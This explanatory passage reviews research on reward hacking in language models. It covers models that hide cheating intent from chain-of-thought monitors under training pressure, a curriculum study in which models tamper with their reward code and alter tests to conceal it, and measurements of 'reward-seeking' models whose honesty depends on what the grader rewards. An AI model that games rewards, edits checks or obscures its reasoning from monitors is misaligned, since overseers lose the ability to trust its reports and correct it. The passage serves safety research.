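A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before acting, and these can reveal an intention to cheat. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor the coding model that skipped its tests. The monitor caught 95 percent of the instances of the two main hacks when it had access to the reasoning, and 60 percent when it had only the actions.

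When Baker and colleagues penalized a model whenever the monitor found a bad intention in its reasoning, the model kept cheating but learned not to write about it, and the monitor missed most of the cheating that remained. They advise against putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning, even if that means giving up some improvement in behaviour, because the reasoning is useful for oversight only while it still reflects what the model is doing.

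This complicates rewards for reasoning steps, because a process reward model puts similar pressure on the text by rewarding reasoning that looks right. Proof-of-Use also scores the verdict the agent states in its reasoning, but its evidence test is harder to satisfy with words alone because it changes the passages and checks whether the verdict changes too.

Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep that reasoning revealing. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing only a model's outputs can also make its reasoning less revealing. One cause is that a model trained to produce harmless-looking outputs may start to produce harmless-looking reasoning too. Another is that harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

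Some reasoning about graders never appears in the model's output. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training attempts. Neither the prompts nor the model's output in those attempts mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning became more common over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

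### What a curriculum teaches besides the task

A curriculum can also teach an agent to exploit rewards. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early demonstration, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. A model could first earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete.

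In the final test, the model had access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never been trained to change. A model that had completed the curriculum changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or 0.14 percent. In seven of those, it also altered tests to hide what it had done. A model not trained on the curriculum never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. Training the model to stop the earlier forms of cheating reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

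The comparison shows that a habit learned on minor exploits can carry over to a more serious one, although the rate was low and the tasks were built to be exploited. It can't show whether the order mattered, because the second model never trained on the gameable tasks.

Højmark and colleagues looked for a more general habit, which they call reward-seeking: acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. They therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that put the grader in conflict with someone else. In one set of documents, the grader prefers coding style f and users prefer the alternative, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use f, on a log-odds scale:

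$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{users prefer } f)$$

R is the rate at which a copy uses f, and logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means the model favors the grader's preference. The preferences must conflict, because if the documents described only the grader's preference, the model might follow it assuming users shared it. The method also identified the right target in models that Højmark and colleagues had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

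Over the o3 run, the model sided increasingly with the grader on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend varied between tests. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the average changed little. In another test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents set a grader that rewarded task completion against company leadership that valued honesty, or the reverse:

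| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

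These results come from training without safety measures, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare different curricula. The effect may also not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication, found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models were trained differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

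Varied training tasks may be one cause of reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If training is varied enough, reward-seeking can prevail in the model even when it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for testing such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

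Variety could have this effect because it limits how often a narrow trick is reinforced. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 training attempts, divided equally among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced at most 1,000 times if there are ten kinds, and at most ten times if there are 1,000. In either case, all 10,000 attempts can reinforce working out what the grader rewards, so more variety increases that strategy's advantage over narrow tricks.

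Like reward-seeking, doing the task as intended can work on every kind of task, provided that the graders reward it. The risk that agents learn to seek reward instead is greatest when many tasks have flawed checks, because reward-seeking then earns more reward than honest work. A curriculum that keeps generating new kinds of task adds variety, but it may also add flawed checks if nobody inspects them.

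Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to other areas. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. However, Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may also score well on such tests, because it does what it predicts the evaluator will reward.
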